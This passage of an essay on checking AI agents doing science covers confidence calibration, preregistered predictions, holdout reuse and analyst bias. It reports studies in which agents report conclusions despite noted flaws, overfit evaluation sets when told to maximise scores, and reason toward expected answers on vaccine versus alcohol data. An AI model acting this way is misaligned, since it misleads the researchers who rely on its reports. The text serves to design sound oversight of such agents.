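Agents doing scientific work also report confidence that is a poor guide to their accuracy. *AgenticPosesRanker* (2026) describes a GPT-5 agent that judges how a drug molecule sits in a protein. It was right 50 percent of the time when its confidence was high and 75 percent when its confidence was medium, though the benchmark was small. *VIALS* (2026) tested models on interpreting images from the life sciences, and no model was right on more than 30 percent of its high-confidence answers. Two of the models gave high confidence to more than 96 percent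 of their answers, so their confidence gave almost no information about which answers were right.

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, tested whether an agent can judge how stable a conclusion is. They had GPT-5.2-Codex analyse 11 datasets many times, with small changes that should not affect the answer. A supervising agent then read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repeats would give a more positive answer. The correlation between its estimates and the actual share was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on data with the columns shuffled so that there was nothing to find.

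Confidence may also be less reliable for some decisions than for others. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 6 percentage points when a model judged whether evidence was sufficient, and 23 points when it chose the next action. A random reserve takes some of the choices about what to do next away from the agent. But the model was small by current standards (1.7 billion parameters), and each test had only 50 cases.

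An agent's confidence may also rise because it has done more work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent tends to justify an action once it has committed to it, and cites a survey which found that stated confidence inflates as an agent's record grows. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, even though the agent knew less beforehand, but the differences were not always statistically significant. These studies concern separate tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about an agent's confidence in one theory over a long campaign, but they support collecting predictions before results.

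Matching confidence to accuracy on average is not enough either. Suppose 70 percent of an agent's answers are correct. If it gives every answer 70 percent confidence, the match is perfect, but nobody can tell which answers to trust. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The constant 70 percent forecast scores 0.21. An agent with the same accuracy that gives its correct answers 95 percent and its wrong ones 30 percent scores 0.03.

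### Predict first, then score

Random experiments can test a theory if the agent commits itself before it sees the results. The procedure has four steps:

1. A program draws the test experiments at random from a stated distribution and keeps them out of the agent's reach.
2. When a test is due, the agent fixes its current theory and records what it predicts and how far off it expects to be.
3. The laboratory runs the experiment, and the program scores the prediction.
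4. The program saves the score and only then gives the agent the result to use in fitting.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a statistical guarantee for agents that modify themselves, but the guarantee holds only if the agent freezes each candidate update before anyone collects a fresh sample to test it.

The agent has to record its uncertainty because otherwise it could protect a theory by making vague predictions. One suitable score, where higher is better, is

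score = −ln s − miss² / (2s²)

Here s is the typical error the agent expects, including measurement noise. Suppose a confident agent predicts a yield of 2 percent at 105 °C with s = 2, and the result is 38 percent. It scores about −163, while a cautious agent that made the same prediction with s = 40 would score about −4. If the prediction misses by only 1 point, the confident agent scores −0.8 and the cautious one −3.7. An agent therefore scores best by stating its actual uncertainty.

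In the straight-line example, a few random tests are enough to show that the agent is wrong. The agent predicts 1 everywhere, and the truth is x². The gap exceeds 0.3, or three times the noise, wherever x lies between −0.84 and 0.84. A random point reveals the error about 84 percent of the time, and the chance that five random points all miss it is about 1 in 8,000.

Slight errors are harder to detect. If the truth were 0.2x², the agent would predict 0.2 everywhere, and at least one of five random points would miss that prediction by more than three noise units only about 32 percent of the time. A test based on the sum of all five squared misses, in noise units, would detect the error roughly two-thirds of the time, but it would also raise a false alarm in 5 percent of campaigns where the theory is right.

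The same records can show whether the agent is making progress. With the flat line, the typical miss on five random tests would be about 0.74. If the agent then added a squared term and predicted five new points, the typical miss would fall to about 0.11, nearly all of it noise. Five tests are enough to detect an improvement of that size but not one from 0.12 to 0.11, because chance alone moves the estimate by about a third.

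### What a clean record allows

Suppose the agent's theory passes m random tests without a failure. If the theory fails in a share p of the design space, and a test there always reveals the failure, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^m. Setting this to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

After 20 random tests with no failures, the agent can state with 95 percent confidence that its theory fails in less than about 15 percent of the space. The 95 percent describes the procedure. If the theory failed in more than 3/m of the space, m random tests would all pass less than 5 percent of the time. The bound still holds if the agent divides the range into m equal slices and draws one random point from each, because the tests are then no more likely to all pass than with independent draws.

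The bound limits the fraction of the space where the theory fails, but not the size of its errors there. Suppose a curve misses by 38 points over 14 percent of the range and by 2 points elsewhere. Twenty random tests would find no failure about 5 percent of the time, even though the root-mean-square error is √(0.14 × 38² + 0.86 × 2²), or about 14 points. If a test in the failing region detects the failure only half the time, the bound doubles to 6/m.

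A run of tests without a failure also counts only for the theory that was tested. If the agent changes its equation after the twelfth test, the count restarts at zero for the new equation.

However many tests the theory passes, they give no evidence about conditions that the draws never varied. If every vial contained catalyst from one batch, the theory may fail on the next batch. The tests also don't cover temperatures above 120 °C, or a catalyst that ages after the last test. The 15 percent is a share of the distribution that the program drew from, so in the earlier drug-dose example, a theory that passed every test drawn on one scale could still fail for a large share of doses drawn on the other.

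### Why a test wears out

Once the agent has learned from a test result, it can no longer use that result to test the theories it writes afterwards. Suppose five random points show that the straight line is wrong. The agent could then fit a fourth-degree polynomial, which passes exactly through any five points at different settings, so its error on those points would be zero whatever the truth was. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) notes that the usual theory assumes a fresh sample for each analysis, but people often reuse the same one.

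In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose up to eight changes to a machine-learning program in each of 200 rounds, and used the same evaluation set every round to decide which changes to keep. They then checked each accepted change on 50,000 examples that the process had never used. With an evaluation set of 2,000 examples and a common way of choosing changes, 20.7 percent of the accepted changes brought no real improvement.

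Under their remedy, the model learns only whether each change was accepted, and the evidence required for acceptance rises as the run continues. By the tenth round, with two changes accepted, the model could have followed any of 2,304 histories of decisions, and the method accounts for all of them. It accepted no false improvements. But its final programs were about as good as those from the best of the looser methods, so their false acceptances mostly inflated the record of progress without harming the results.

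Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found that reuse did even less to make evaluation scores unreliable. Their agents reused evaluation sets on eight machine-learning tasks, and scores on those sets stayed close to scores on unseen data. Telling the agents only whether each model beat the previous best worked as well as giving them the full score. Overfitting appeared when the researchers gave agents direct access to the evaluation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. Under those conditions, the score at 38 of 102 checkpoints was more than 10 percent better than on unseen data.

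This is reassuring for evaluation sets with thousands of examples but not for a small random reserve. For accuracy on 5,000 examples, Bertran and colleagues' formula guarantees a margin of about 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With ten examples, the margin is 53 points at the first improvement and more than 100 at the seventh, and a margin above 100 guarantees nothing. A laboratory that can run only ten random tests should use each one once as a test and then treat it as ordinary data.

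### Getting more from each test

Drawing test points uniformly at random is a simple way to estimate a theory's error, but not always the most efficient. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) proposes choosing test points where the model is probably wrong, then using importance weights to correct the error estimate for that choice. An agent can also apply these weights to its training data, but the paper uses them only to measure the error of a fixed model.

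Suppose the program in the temperature example draws half its tests from 95 to 120 °C, a quarter of the range, because the curve seems more likely to be wrong there. Each result from that region gets a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and each result from elsewhere gets 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. The chance that at least one of ten tests lands in the hidden band rises from 40 to 65 percent. The estimate of the curve's squared error is as precise as one from about twice as many uniform draws.

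Kossen and colleagues found similar savings on image classifiers. Active testing needed about a quarter as many labelled images as uniform draws on simpler datasets and about half as many on a harder one. The results depended heavily on which model guided the choice of test images. When they used one network's own uncertainty to pick its test images, the estimates were worse than with uniform draws, because the network was confident about some of its mistakes. A random forest was the best guide for that network because it made different mistakes, which helped it find the network's.

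An agent's bell curves would be an equally bad guide to the hidden band. Kossen and colleagues also give every point a minimum chance of selection, which limits the damage from a bad guide. An agent could use a guide that doesn't depend on its theory, such as a flexible smooth curve, and choose a fixed share of its tests uniformly at random.

The program has to log the probability of each draw when it makes the draw. The probability depends on the guide's current predictions, and nobody can reliably reconstruct it after the guide has changed. Without these probabilities, the average miss has no clear meaning, because most of the tests came from places where the program expected trouble.

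### When the data are fair but the analysis is not

A random number generator can choose the experiments, but an agent still has to interpret the results. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) showed in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* how much interpretation can change a conclusion. They gave agents a dataset and a question, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Half the agents received a paragraph stating one prior belief, and the other half received one stating the opposite belief. All received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

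On the immigration question, agents with opposing beliefs tended to report opposite effects. The gap between their average estimates was 72 percent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views that analysed the same data. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to remove any real effect, the gap between the agents shrank but did not disappear.

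The gap was close to zero in the first round, grew as the agents chose what to try next, and grew again when each agent chose which model to report. Agents that favoured immigration more often measured it by yearly arrivals, which tended to give positive results, and less often by the number of immigrants already living in a country, which tended to give negative ones. Both measures are defensible. An AI reviewer passed 86 percent of the analyses from all four questions, and a majority of a panel of human experts passed 78 percent of a sample.

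The agents in that study were told what to believe, but agents also have beliefs of their own. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave agents identical synthetic medical records that contained a real harmful effect, and described the exposure as either alcohol or a COVID-19 vaccine. GLM-5.2 found the effect in every alcohol run but in only 12 percent of the vaccine runs. After Claude Opus 4.8 had fitted the correct model, it ran an average of about one further command when the exposure was alcohol and more than four further commands when it was the vaccine, as if the result needed more checking.

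A fixed analysis plan should reduce this freedom. When Yang told GLM-5.2 which effect to estimate, the gap between alcohol and the vaccine fell from 88 to 72 percentage points. It fell to 54 when he also pointed out which variables came after the exposure and so did not belong in the analysis. Miao and colleagues still found a gap after fixing the quantity to estimate, because the agents could choose everything else. GPT-5.6 Sol was the steadiest of Yang's four agents, and its reasoning showed that it often applied one rule regardless of intermediate results.

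The plan for a random experiment can be almost complete before the draw. It can state how the program calculates the yield from the raw signal, how large a miss counts as a failure, how many times to repeat a failed test, and which faults justify discarding a result. The agent then cannot dismiss a surprising yield by blaming a contaminated vial. The plan cannot cover what the agent concludes from the test, because nobody can write down in advance how to explain a surprise.

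Miao and colleagues propose a check on the remaining freedom in how to analyse the data. Many agents with different starting beliefs analyse the same data, and the m-value is the probability that one of their acceptable analyses gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one. On the immigration question, 13.5 percent of the analyses that human teams had reported fell in the most extreme 5 percent of the agents' results. Building the comparison cost about $100. A low m-value is a reason to look closely at an analysis but doesn't show that it is wrong, since most of the agents could be making the same mistake.

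The evaluator should also be separate from the agent. Fei and colleagues found that agents usually reported conclusions even after noting serious flaws in them. They suggest that the software could refuse a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, and they argue for checking the method in ways the agent doesn't control. The evaluator needs the log of every analysis, the recorded predictions and the raw results, because it would miss much of what Miao and colleagues found if it saw only the final report.

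An evaluator can also run the agent on data that contain no real relationship. Rewolinski and colleagues compared each agent's answers on real data with its answers on shuffled data. For each of the 11 datasets, at least one run gave a positive answer, but on six of them the positive conclusion failed at least one of the researchers' two checks. In the temperature example, the evaluator could shuffle the yields among the temperatures and ask the agent to analyse them. If the agent still reported a peak near 62 °C, its conclusion would come more from its expectations than from the measurements.

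An ordinary program should do as much of the scoring as it can, because a second language model may share the agent's expectations. Comparing a recorded prediction with a result takes only arithmetic. Deciding whether a new theory really explains a failed prediction takes judgement, but the evaluator can still test the theory's prediction for the next randomly chosen experiment.
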